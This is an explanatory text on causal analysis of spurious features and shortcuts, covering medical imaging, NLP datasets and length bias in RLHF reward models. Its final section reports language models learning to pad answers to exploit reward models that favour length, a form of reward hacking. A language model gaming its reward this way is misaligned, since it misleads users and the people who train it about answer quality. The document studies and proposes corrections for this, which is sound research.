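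A feature that is only an effect of the label's causes also adds no predictive information once the model has those causes, so dropping it doesn't reduce accuracy. The prescription, for example, would be redundant if the data included a measurement of neurodegeneration. In practice, measurements of the causes are noisy, so the feature usually keeps some predictive value. If clerks miscode the department one time in ten, style still helps to identify it.

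Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built this structure artificially in book reviews, news articles and film plots. For each text they drew a random binary U, which influenced the label in the same way in every environment. They then gave the text a feature that depended on a copy of U. The copy's error rate did vary, from 1% in one training environment to 10% in the other and 100% in the test. If, for illustration, U matches the label in 80% of texts, the added feature points to the right label in 79%, 74% and 20% of texts respectively.

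That test reverses the feature completely, which would rarely happen in a real deployment. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that learning from confounded associations is "not inherently problematic" and that people often set up machine-learning problems to rely on them. Tools that highlight the parts of an input behind a prediction cannot distinguish stable associations from unstable ones. They may show that the model uses the printed text on an X-ray, but someone still has to know why the text correlates with pneumonia and whether that correlation will last.

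### A link between a cause and the label

In the pneumonia example from the previous section, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because the hospital tended to send patients with asthma to intensive care. Now make intensive care the suspect feature, Z. It is a mediator between asthma and death:

asthma → Z → Y, and D → Z

The treatment is the valid predictor in this graph, even though people often distrust treatment variables because they reflect local policy. Leaving it out makes asthma an unreliable predictor.

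Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under ordinary care, compared with 10% of those without. Under intensive care, the figures are 6% and 3%. If a hospital gives intensive care to 90% of the patients with asthma and 20% of the others, the death rates are 7.4% and 8.6%, so asthma looks slightly protective. At a hospital that gives intensive care to nobody, the death rates are 20% and 10%.

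A model that uses only asthma leaves the path D → Z → Y open, and adding intensive care (Z) as an input blocks it. When the model is meant to help decide whom to admit, no one yet knows who will get intensive care, but the developer can set Z to "none" to get the predicted risk without intensive care.

This works only if intensive care and death share no unmeasured cause. Severity of illness is clearly a shared cause, since doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care. If the records omit severity, conditioning on Z opens the path D → Z ← severity → Y, and the mediator fails for the same reason as smoking did.

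### An effect of the label

Suppose Y causes Z, as melanoma causes an irregular border on a mole. Two shifts matter here, and each needs a different response.

If the disease starts to present differently, the graph has an arrow from D to Z, and the path D → Z ← Y is open. The feature then fails, as weight loss did when wider screening caught cancers earlier, and the training data contain no information about the new relation between Z and Y.

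If only the prevalence of the disease changes, the graph is D → Y → Z. Strictly speaking, every feature now fails the stability test, because D points directly at Y, but the failure is easy to repair. Write Bayes' rule in terms of odds, with π for the prevalence P(Y=1):

P(Y=1 | Z) / P(Y=0 | Z) = [P(Z | Y=1) / P(Z | Y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the feature appears with the disease than without it. It depends only on how Y produces Z, so it is stable. The second factor is the *prior odds*, and it is the only thing that changes. To move a prediction to a new site, divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

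new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a melanoma classifier trained on equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles gives a lesion a 90% probability of being melanoma, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1. The clinic using the classifier finds melanoma in 2% of lesions, so its prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The adjusted odds are 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184, which is a probability of 15.5%.

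Shifts this large are common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers deliberately train many medical models on more balanced classes than occur in use. The paper's main condition for the adjustment is that the original scores must be meaningful as probabilities. In the example, if the classifier is overconfident and reports 99% for lesions that are melanoma only 90% of the time, the formula gives 67% when the right answer is still 15.5%, so an error of 9 percentage points grows to more than 50.

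Often nobody knows the new prevalence. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) lists several ways to handle this, including an iterative method from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002). The method starts from the old prevalence, adjusts the score of every new case, takes the average adjusted score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It needs no new labels, but it does need good scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating them first because classifiers are often overconfident. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) adds that the method is not a consistent estimator of the new prevalence when the model is miscalibrated, so collecting more cases may not bring the estimate closer to the true value. Because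 the method only rescales probabilities, a class to which the model wrongly assigns zero probability stays at zero.

Whether a change in prevalence justifies the adjustment depends on why the prevalence changed. Flores and colleagues restrict the adjustment to the graph D → Y → X and treat D → X → Y as a separate problem. Suppose lung cancer becomes more common only because more people smoke. If 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get it, and the share of smokers rises from 20% to 40%, the prevalence rises from 2.8% to 4.6%. A smoker's risk is still 10%, but applying the formula would raise the estimate to 16%.

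### A link between the label and the input

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Once doctors have diagnosed it, they often insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and the tube shows up on later X-rays:

Y → Z → X, and Y → X

The drain (Z) is a mediator between the disease and the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax images in CXR14, a large chest X-ray dataset, contain a drain. Those patients are already being treated, so they are least at risk if a model misses the diagnosis. A model can score well on the dataset by detecting drains and still be of little use to untreated patients, who need the diagnosis more.

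Models do respond to chest drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached small classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP, a model for chest X-rays, to see where the information appears. Confidence in pneumothorax stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then diverged. Among patients without pneumothorax, those with a drain got higher scores than those without one.

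Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured how much relying on chest drains can harm a pneumothorax classifier. They trained classifiers on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A standard network scored 0.995 when the positive cases had drains and the negative cases did not. It scored 0.23 when only the negative cases had drains, so it usually ranked a negative case with a drain above a positive case without one.

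They explain the drain's effect through the prior odds. An ordinarily trained model learns a separate prevalence for each group. If the two classes are equally common, the prevalence in these data is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among those without. An image whose lungs give no evidence either way therefore scores 75% if it shows a drain and 25% if it doesn't. Kina and Petersen adjusted both groups to the same prevalence, which in this example brings both scores to 50%. The AUROC was then 0.73 in both situations. The network had already captured evidence about the lungs, but the drain had outweighed it. However, the test set had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

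Whether the drain is a shortcut depends on when the model runs. If it screens patients on arrival, nobody has had a drain inserted for the current illness. The mechanism P(Z | Y) has changed, so D has an arrow to Z and the path D → Z ← Y is open. The absence of a drain is also misleading, because the model divides the odds by three for every untreated patient. If a hospital uses the model to search its own archive, and its treatment policy has not changed, D has no arrow to Z and the drain is a valid predictor. If the only difference is that pneumothorax is rarer, the prior-odds adjustment is enough.

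### Whether every mediated effect is a shortcut

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) takes a stricter view of mediators. Its *standard anti-causal model* divides the connections between label and image into three kinds: the direct path Y → X, paths through mediators, and non-causal paths through confounders or selection. It assumes that only the direct path carries stable, relevant information and treats the other two kinds as bias.

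They then split the difference that the label makes to the prediction Ŷ. In the X-ray example, compare the predictions for people with pneumothorax to those for people without it. The direct part is the change we would get by giving healthy people the disease while leaving their drains as they were. The mediated part is the further change from letting doctors insert drains. The spurious part is whatever difference remains, for example because the two groups went to hospitals with different scanners. With M for the mediators and Z for the variables on non-causal paths, Kavak and colleagues prove that the mediated and spurious parts are both zero if

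Ŷ ⊥ M, Z | Y

Among cases with the same label, the predictions are independent of the mediators and the spurious variables. The direct part is then also the same at every observed value of M and Z.

The mathematics is useful, but both it and the experiment that tests it on mediators assume that mediators are unwanted. Kavak and colleagues generated three-dimensional images of ellipsoids in which the label, the angle of rotation, also affected the object's size, position and brightness. For the test, they fixed those features by intervention, so the features no longer depended on the angle. A model that relied on them was therefore bound to do badly, but size and brightness would have helped if they had still followed the angle in the test set.

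Judging a feature by whether its path is direct has a deeper problem. A path is direct only if the graph shows no variable in between, and anyone can add one. Pneumothorax puts air around the lung, and the air pushes the lung's edge inward, where it appears on the X-ray. The position of the lung's edge is therefore a mediator, just as the drain is. If someone included it in M, the model would have to ignore the main sign of the disease under this criterion. The two features differ because a new hospital can change its policy on drains but not the effect of air on a lung.

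Kavak and colleagues partly accept this. They write that some mediated effects may be desirable and suggest leaving those mediators out of the criterion, although this becomes harder if the mediators affect one another. Choosing which to leave out requires a view about deployment, so their model needs the same information as the shift-based approach. Their default is still a sensible precaution when every mediator on the list comes from local practice and nobody can find out how the next hospital works, but it discards valid signal when the mediators are part of the disease.

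### A correlate produced by selection

Z and Y may also correlate only because both affect which cases enter the data:

Z → S ← Y

Kavak and colleagues used this structure in a test on photographs of faces. The label was the pose, and Z was the angle of the lighting. They kept only images in which the two roughly matched according to a formula, so the lighting predicted the pose in the selected images even though it does not affect pose.

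A correlation like this is valid as long as the same selection rule operates in deployment, because D then has no arrow to S. If the rule changes, or the model handles cases that the rule would have excluded, D has an arrow to S. The path D → S ← Y is then open, as in the hospital readmission example, and the feature fails. Grunenwald and colleagues simulated such a change by making the feature agree with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test texts.

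Selection does not always do this. Castro and colleagues separate the cases according to what the selection depends on:

- If it depends only on the image, P(Y | X) carries over to the full population, although a model that fits the data poorly may still need reweighting.
- If it depends only on the label, it amounts to a change in prevalence, and the prior-odds adjustment corrects it. Rebalancing the classes before training is selection of this type.
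- If it depends on both, it creates a new correlation, and correcting it requires knowledge of the selection rule or data on other variables.

It can be hard to tell which case applies. Castro and colleagues point out that patients get a biopsy only if a skin examination raises suspicion, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general. If doctors chose whom to biopsy based only on what the photograph shows, P(Y | X) would be the same in the dataset as in moles generally. But they may also consider a family history of melanoma. A harmless-looking mole would then be in the dataset only because the patient had some other risk factor, so melanoma would be more common among these moles than among harmless-looking moles elsewhere.

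### Skin markings in full

Surgical ink combines several of these issues. Butler and colleagues draw a graph for it, which in the notation used here is:

Y ← U → A → X

A → Z → X, and D → Z

U is the disease, Y the biopsy result, A the appearance of the skin, Z the ink and X the photograph. Doctors look at the skin and mark what worries them, which gives A → Z. Their habits differ, which gives D → Z. ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, shows some sign of this variety. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes ink marks there in black, purple, green, red and blue, some on the lesion and some on the surrounding skin.

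Ink does not cause melanoma, and the lab result does not cause the ink, since the doctor draws it first. The path Z ← A ← U → Y connects the ink (Z) to the label (Y). The label's cause (U) affects the skin's appearance (A), which in turn affects whether the doctor draws the ink.

Next, apply the test to each set of inputs a model might use:

| Inputs | Paths from D to Y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ink only | D → Z ← A ← U → Y is open, because Z is a collider and the model conditions on it | Unstable |
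| Appearance only | Z blocks the path, because the model conditions on neither Z nor anything downstream of it | Stable |
| Appearance and ink | A blocks the path | Stable, and the ink is redundant |
| Photograph | The path is open, because X is downstream of Z | Unstable |

Real models use the photograph. If it showed the skin's appearance completely, a perfect model could recover A from it, and the ink would add no information. Actual models miss things that a trained doctor notices, so the ink does add information. The doctor may also know things that no photograph contains. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions that feeling the lesion helps in estimating a melanoma's thickness before surgery. If touch affects what doctors mark, the graph needs another path from U to Z, and the ink would improve predictions even for a model that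 extracted everything from the photograph.

Another set of invented figures illustrates the shifts. At the training clinic, 10% of lesions are melanomas, and staff mark 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the other lesions.

| Change at the new clinic | Melanoma among marked lesions | Melanoma among unmarked lesions | Verdict on the ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 2.7% | Valid predictor |
| Staff mark every lesion | 10% | No such lesions | Shortcut |
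| Staff mark nothing | No such lesions | 10% | Shortcut |
| Melanoma falls to 2% of lesions | 7.5% | 0.5% | Valid after adjusting the prior odds |

A model that relies on ink may be more dangerous at the clinic that marks nothing than at the other one, because it would underestimate the risk of every melanoma at the clinic without markings. The last row assumes that the biopsy is accurate, so that Y and U are practically the same, and that melanomas look the same at both clinics. The prior-odds formula turns 31% into 7.5% and 2.7% into 0.5%.

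The ink experiment described at the start was a real test of the second row, since the investigators marked every lesion. Marking caused more false alarms and raised the number of melanomas the classifier caught from 22 of 23 to all 23, which is what we would expect if ink raises every score. According to *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, the AUROC also fell from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink therefore did not raise every score by the same amount, because that would have left the ranking of the lesions, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Stricter thresholds for marked lesions would remove many of the false alarms but would not fully undo the effect of the ink, although 23 melanomas are too few to measure the remaining effect precisely.

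Butler and colleagues add that clinics may differ in whom they refer for biopsy, which links D to Y. A model could then recognise the clinic from the style of the marking and predict melanoma more often for clinics that found more of it in the training data.

Whether the ink is a shortcut also depends on the label. If the label is the doctor's opinion instead of the biopsy, the same suspicion produces both the label and the ink, so the ink nearly reveals the label. The study of invasive and in situ melanomas, by contrast, kept photographs with surgical markings because every lesion in the data needed removal, so the markings were unlikely to distinguish the two classes. The paper notes that doctors may still outline thicker melanomas differently, which would leave a weak arrow A → Z.

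### Roles and shifts

Each verdict in the next table assumes that D has only the arrow named at the top of the column. D → Y means that the label's causes in the graph now produce it differently or, if it has no causes there, that its prevalence has changed. If D has no arrow to anything in the graph, every feature in the table is either valid or redundant.

| Role of Z | Example | D → Z | D → Y | Other ways to fail |
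|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the label, with no unmeasured common cause | Smoking, with occupation recorded | Valid | Shortcut | None in this graph |
| Cause that shares an unmeasured cause U with the label | Smoking, with occupation missing | Shortcut | Shortcut | D → U |
| Confounder of the label and the input | Age in brain scans | Valid, and dropping it makes the scan unreliable | Shortcut | An unmeasured cause shared with the label |
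| Effect of the label's cause U, with U unmeasured | X-ray style, donepezil, ink | Shortcut | Shortcut | D → U, unless Y pins down U |
| Effect of the label's cause U, with U measured | X-ray style, with the department recorded | Redundant | Redundant | Errors in measuring U |
| Mediator between a cause and the label | Intensive care | Valid | Shortcut | An unmeasured cause shared with the label, such as severity |
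| Effect of the label | Irregular border of a melanoma | Shortcut | Valid after adjusting the prior odds | Miscalibrated scores |
| Mediator between the label and the input | Chest drain | Shortcut | Valid after adjusting the prior odds | Miscalibrated scores |
| Correlate produced by selection | Lighting and pose | Valid | Valid after adjusting the prior odds | D → S |

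## Features that mix real signal with a shortcut

The roles considered so far mostly connect a feature to the label in one way, but in language a feature is often connected in two. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and people asked to write a contradiction also use it out of habit. That habit may differ in another group of writers, while the grammar stays the same. A model should therefore keep using the word without relying on how often the training writers used it.

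### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that for tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives information about the label. With two equally common labels, that means P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.5 for every word Z. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

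They attribute such correlations to the way people collect data, which they model as rejection. A collector draws examples from a balanced distribution. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, the collector discards the example with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining reviews that contain the word, the share of positive ones is

P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, this is 56%. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. At a threshold of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times has to reach 60% to differ significantly from 50%, but a word that occurs 10,000 times only has to reach 51%. A rejection rate of 4% is enough to produce that 51%, so a large dataset will almost inevitably fail the test.

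Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset for *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. Many words failed the test, including common ones such as "for" and "to". The researchers then gave a trained model single words with no other text. Words strongly correlated with a label raised the model's average probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly correlated words.

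This is good evidence that models learn word frequencies, but whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, and object only to using it to test whether a machine understands language. Their balanced distribution is one choice of shift family, and few deployments will resemble it.

### A grammar of pizza and negation

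Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* with a toy grammar in which a word's correlation with the label does not match its effect on the label. Every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The label Y is the sentiment, which depends only on the verb and the adjective, so this is a causal-direction task.

The subject comes first. The grammar produces the four combinations of food and sentiment with these probabilities:

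| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. If α = 0.6, that is 80%, so "pizza" is a strong predictor, even though replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence. On a website whose reviewers prefer sushi, with α = −0.6, the share would be 20%.

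Now take the verb and the adjective. A positive review uses a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative review uses a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious"). Half of all reviews are positive, so Bayes' rule gives the following shares for some illustrative values:

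| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, among reviews with a negated verb | Positive, among reviews with a favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 14% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, positive and negative reviewers use negation equally often, so it is uninformative, but deleting it would still reverse the sentiment of every sentence that contains it. In the last row, neither word predicts the label on its own, but together they determine it completely.

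The grammar meets Gardner and colleagues' standard only when α = 0 and both β values are 0.5. Reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Ordinary usage violates these conditions even when the people collecting the data introduce no bias.

Suppose word frequencies differ between websites, so that the shift node D points at the subject, the verb and the adjective. A model that uses only negation is unstable, because the path D → adjective → Y is open. A model that uses both the verb and the adjective blocks every path from D to Y, so it is right at any value of α or β. "Not" is therefore a shortcut when a model uses it alone, but a valid predictor when the model uses it with the adjective.

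This assumes that words keep their meanings, which Eisenstein considers safer than assuming constant frequencies. He concludes that nobody can define spuriousness without domain knowledge. Under his grammar, there is no more reason to distrust "not" than "delicious", though researchers have often singled out negation.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure a feature's effect on the label with two counterfactual probabilities. Write Y(Z=z) for the label that a text would have had if its feature Z had taken the value z. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed:

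PN = P( Y(Z≠z) ≠ y | Z=z, Y=y )

The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the chance that an example with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature:

PS = P( Y(Z=z) = y | Z≠z, Y≠y )

Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average over contexts. When they change a word, they replace it with a random one that fits the sentence.

In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing Spielberg's name with any other director's would leave the review positive, and adding his name to a negative review would not make it positive, so PN and PS are both about zero for his name. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Replacing "not" with "also" would remove the contradiction, so PN is high for "not". PS is low, because adding "not" to an arbitrary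 hypothesis often produces a sentence that the premise neither supports nor rules out.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that this makes nearly every word in a language spurious to some degree. The probability of necessity (PN) is more useful, because it separates irrelevant features such as the director's name from necessary ones such as "not". PS can also mislead. In Eisenstein's grammar, adding negation to any plain sentence flips its sentiment, so negation has a PS of 100% for both the positive and negative labels, even though its presence may not help predict a sentence's label at all.

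To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly sampled examples, then relabelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for *lexical overlap* (the hypothesis reusing the premise's words) and 0 for punctuation. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 examples, but the gap between the necessary features and the irrelevant one is large.

A necessary feature can have an accidental correlation as well. Crowdworkers who wrote contradictions for inference datasets often just negated the premise, which adds a non-causal path to the graph:

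Z → Y, and Z ← U → Y

Here Z is negation and U is the writer's approach to the task. For the director's name, only the path through U exists.

The *entangled part* of an input is the part with causal links to both the label and the suspect feature. An association is *purely spurious* when it arises only from confounding or selection and the entangled part contains no information about the label. The director's name has a purely spurious association with sentiment, so a model can safely ignore it. But a model that ignored "not" could not tell "will grow" from "will not grow".

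### What debiasing does to a necessary feature

Joshi and colleagues tested whether standard corrections work equally well on necessary and irrelevant features. They used the language model RoBERTa-large and another inference dataset, MNLI. The necessary features were lexical overlap and negation. They created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, so that 90% of those examples were neutral.

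The problem is also harder to measure when the feature is necessary. With "!!", a tester can delete the marks and see whether the prediction changes. Changing the overlap often changes the right answer too, so testers instead look for pairs with high overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of such pairs from HANS, a test set built for this purpose, compared with 93.6% of high-overlap pairs from MNLI itself. But the HANS pairs also require the model to understand passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so the low score can't all be attributed to overlap.

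Balancing resamples the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues gave each group of examples the same mix of labels, trained on one group and tested on the other. A model unaffected by the feature should do equally well on both. Models did so for "!!", but those trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the right answer was entailment.

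The likely reason is that the groups require different knowledge. High-overlap examples may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap examples may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold. Balancing removes the accidental correlation but does not add examples of unfamiliar combinations. Joshi and colleagues suggest that to learn these combinations, models need more such examples or need to be larger.

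**Removal.** Another correction deletes the feature from the model's *representation*, the list of numbers it uses to represent a text. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to detect the feature in the representation, erased the direction the probe had used, and repeated both steps. After about 300 rounds, the probe could no longer detect overlap reliably. At that point, accuracy on the inference task fell sharply for high-overlap pairs without entailment, and less on average across all pairs. When the researchers erased negation, accuracy stayed high for longer and then dropped suddenly. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy.

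We would expect these losses if the model represents "not" as part of larger units such as "not good", because erasing the word would also damage those units. But this many rounds of erasure could also destroy unrelated information in a representation of 1,024 numbers, so removing the feature may not account for the entire loss.

Researchers had been surprised to find that probes could sometimes detect a spurious feature more easily after debiasing than before. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the effect under controlled conditions with sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, whether or not the sequence contained a "2". In the other, a "2" reversed the label, so models needed it to predict the label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between "2" and the label, "2" became harder to detect in models trained on the first task but remained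 easy to detect in models trained on the second, even with no correlation.

They then repeated the measurement on the language data, using a *compression* score that is higher when a probe can extract the feature more easily:

| Training method | Negation | Lexical overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
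| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Group-DRO and debiased focal loss give more weight to examples that a model using only the feature would get wrong. No method made negation or overlap harder to extract. Subsampling and Group-DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, but debiased focal loss did not, so a low probability of necessity (PN) does not guarantee that a feature will become harder to extract.

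A debiased model must still represent "not" to capture the meaning of "not good", so a probe that detects the word is poor evidence that the debiasing failed. A more useful test is whether the model still predicts a contradiction from "not" when the rest of the sentence supports a different label.

### Answer length in reward models

Length raises the same problem in chatbot training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Let Y be the person's preference and Z the length of the answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early causal analysis of the problem, scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length.

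A longer answer may be more complete, or it may contain more padding. Let C be completeness and P padding, and suppose for now that people care only about completeness:

D → P → Z ← C → Y

The arrow from D to P is there because deployment changes the answers. A language model trained against a reward model that favours length can learn to pad its answers. Length is a collider on this path, so a reward model that relies on length alone is unstable, for the same reason as the donepezil prescription in the dementia example.

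Some invented numbers show how the signal decays. Measure C and P in sentences, let them vary independently, and let length be their sum. The amount of useful content to expect from one extra sentence is then

Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(P))

If the variance of useful content is 4 and the variance of padding, Var(P), is 1 in the training data, an extra sentence of length predicts 0.8 more sentences of useful content. If the language model learns to pad and Var(P) rises to 16, an extra sentence predicts only 0.2 more, but the reward model would still reward it as if it predicted 0.8.

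Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the effect of treating answer length purely as a bias. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions. One correction balanced the data by length. Another, Odin, splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and discards the length score. Their own method keeps both scores and weights the length score according to the question.

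| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37% | 44% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39% | 45% |
| Question-dependent length | 63.2% | 47% | 30% |

The blanket corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where people chose the longer answer, and overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues call those pairs "length-sensitive", but some of them may not be, because the pairs were sorted only by which answer people chose, and people can choose a longer answer because it is correct. Higher agreement with people also does not prove that a model has kept the valid part of the length signal, since people may favour length for its own sake. The question-dependent method did not always beat the ordinary model, scoring 63.3% against 64.5% with Llama-3-8B as the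 base.

Several recent methods use causal ideas to make the correction more selective. They differ in whether they actually change an answer's length.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, consider it too hard to rewrite a 100-word answer as a 50-word one, so they sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. One version compares all answers, and another compares chosen and rejected answers separately. Language models trained with either version won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty, and stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the rankings.

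However, the penalty treats length as entirely spurious. If 70% of long answers are complete, compared with 40% of short ones, a reward model that scored only completeness would give long answers a higher average score. The version of the penalty that compares all answers would penalise the model for that difference. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models still recognised answers that needed to be long.

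*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the representation into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part, which is meant to hold attributes such as length. Training pushes information that predicts people's preferences out of the non-causal part. But a shortcut such as length also predicts preferences, so this objective doesn't keep it out of the causal part, although a limit on how much information the causal part can hold may help.

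The results were nevertheless good. On mathematics problems, the new reward model's average reward hardly varied with answer length, whereas the other reward models gave long answers lower scores. The language model trained with the new reward model solved 74.0% of problems of familiar types, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative, and 89.6% of problems of unfamiliar types, compared with 88.5%. Because mathematics answers can be checked, these gains are evidence that the method discarded little valid signal there. For open-ended dialogue, Yang and colleagues used another language model as the judge.

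Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) do intervene on length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to change either the length or the content while keeping the other the same. They counted a pair as biased if changing only the length reversed a reward model's preference in more than half of the comparisons for that pair. Of 49,861 pairs drawn from examples where people had chosen the longer answer, 47% met this criterion.

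They then retrained the reward model on the rewrites. If answer A beat answer B at its original length but lost once it was cut to B's length, they trained the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer an original answer to a version of the same length with worse content.

On pairs where people had chosen a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. A language model trained with the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 37%, up from 19%, and its answers were 45% shorter. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33% to 53%. All four categories scored between 49% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced. The retraining clearly removed a preference for length. The benchmark scores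 provide little evidence that a preference for good content replaced it, although the language model's results suggest that the reward model gained some.

*CoLD* (2025) extends the approach to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, where it tries to separate correctness from length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. These other features need the same scrutiny as length because a paragraph break, for example, can also make an answer clearer.

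Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in reward models that developers had already trained to have no length bias. In one of these models, a further adjustment raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty can also push a language model towards a different shortcut. They trained a small Llama model with the same penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word), whether it was part of a useful caveat or padding. The largest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. The model's answers also expressed more confidence, and that confidence became a worse guide to whether they were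 right. Their explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score unhedged answers as confident.

### What it takes to split a feature

Preference data record the length of each answer and which answer won, but many ways of dividing length into completeness and padding fit the data equally well. Lamparth and colleagues name three kinds of extra information that could show which division is correct: interventions, gold labels and invariance across distributions.

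An intervention changes the padding and leaves the content alone, as Kim and colleagues tried to do. Their method rests on three assumptions:

- content and length together describe an answer well enough, and affect the reward only through the answer;
- an editor can change either one without changing the other;
- when two answers are about equally long, any preference between them reflects content.

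The editing assumption is the most likely to fail. If shortening an answer removes a necessary qualification, the new training pair trains the reward model to give that qualification no value. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the edits preserved meaning, but they took the reversed preferences from a reward model. Asking people to compare the shortened answers would test the assumption more directly. The content assumption also fails when the user asks for a particular length, such as a 500-word essay.

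Gold labels can measure completeness, the part of the length signal worth keeping. For each question, experts could list the points that a complete answer must cover and mark which answers cover them. Using completeness as an input blocks the path D → P → Z ← C → Y, and length becomes redundant unless readers care about length itself. If they do, the graph needs an arrow Z → Y, and the developer has to decide whether the label should be what people choose or how good the answer is. An annotator's preference for long answers is a valid predictor of the choice, but it should not count towards quality.

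Testing for invariance requires environments in which the amount of padding varies while the value of completeness stays the same. Answers written under a strict word limit and answers by writers paid per word might provide that contrast.

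## When an unstable feature is still worth using

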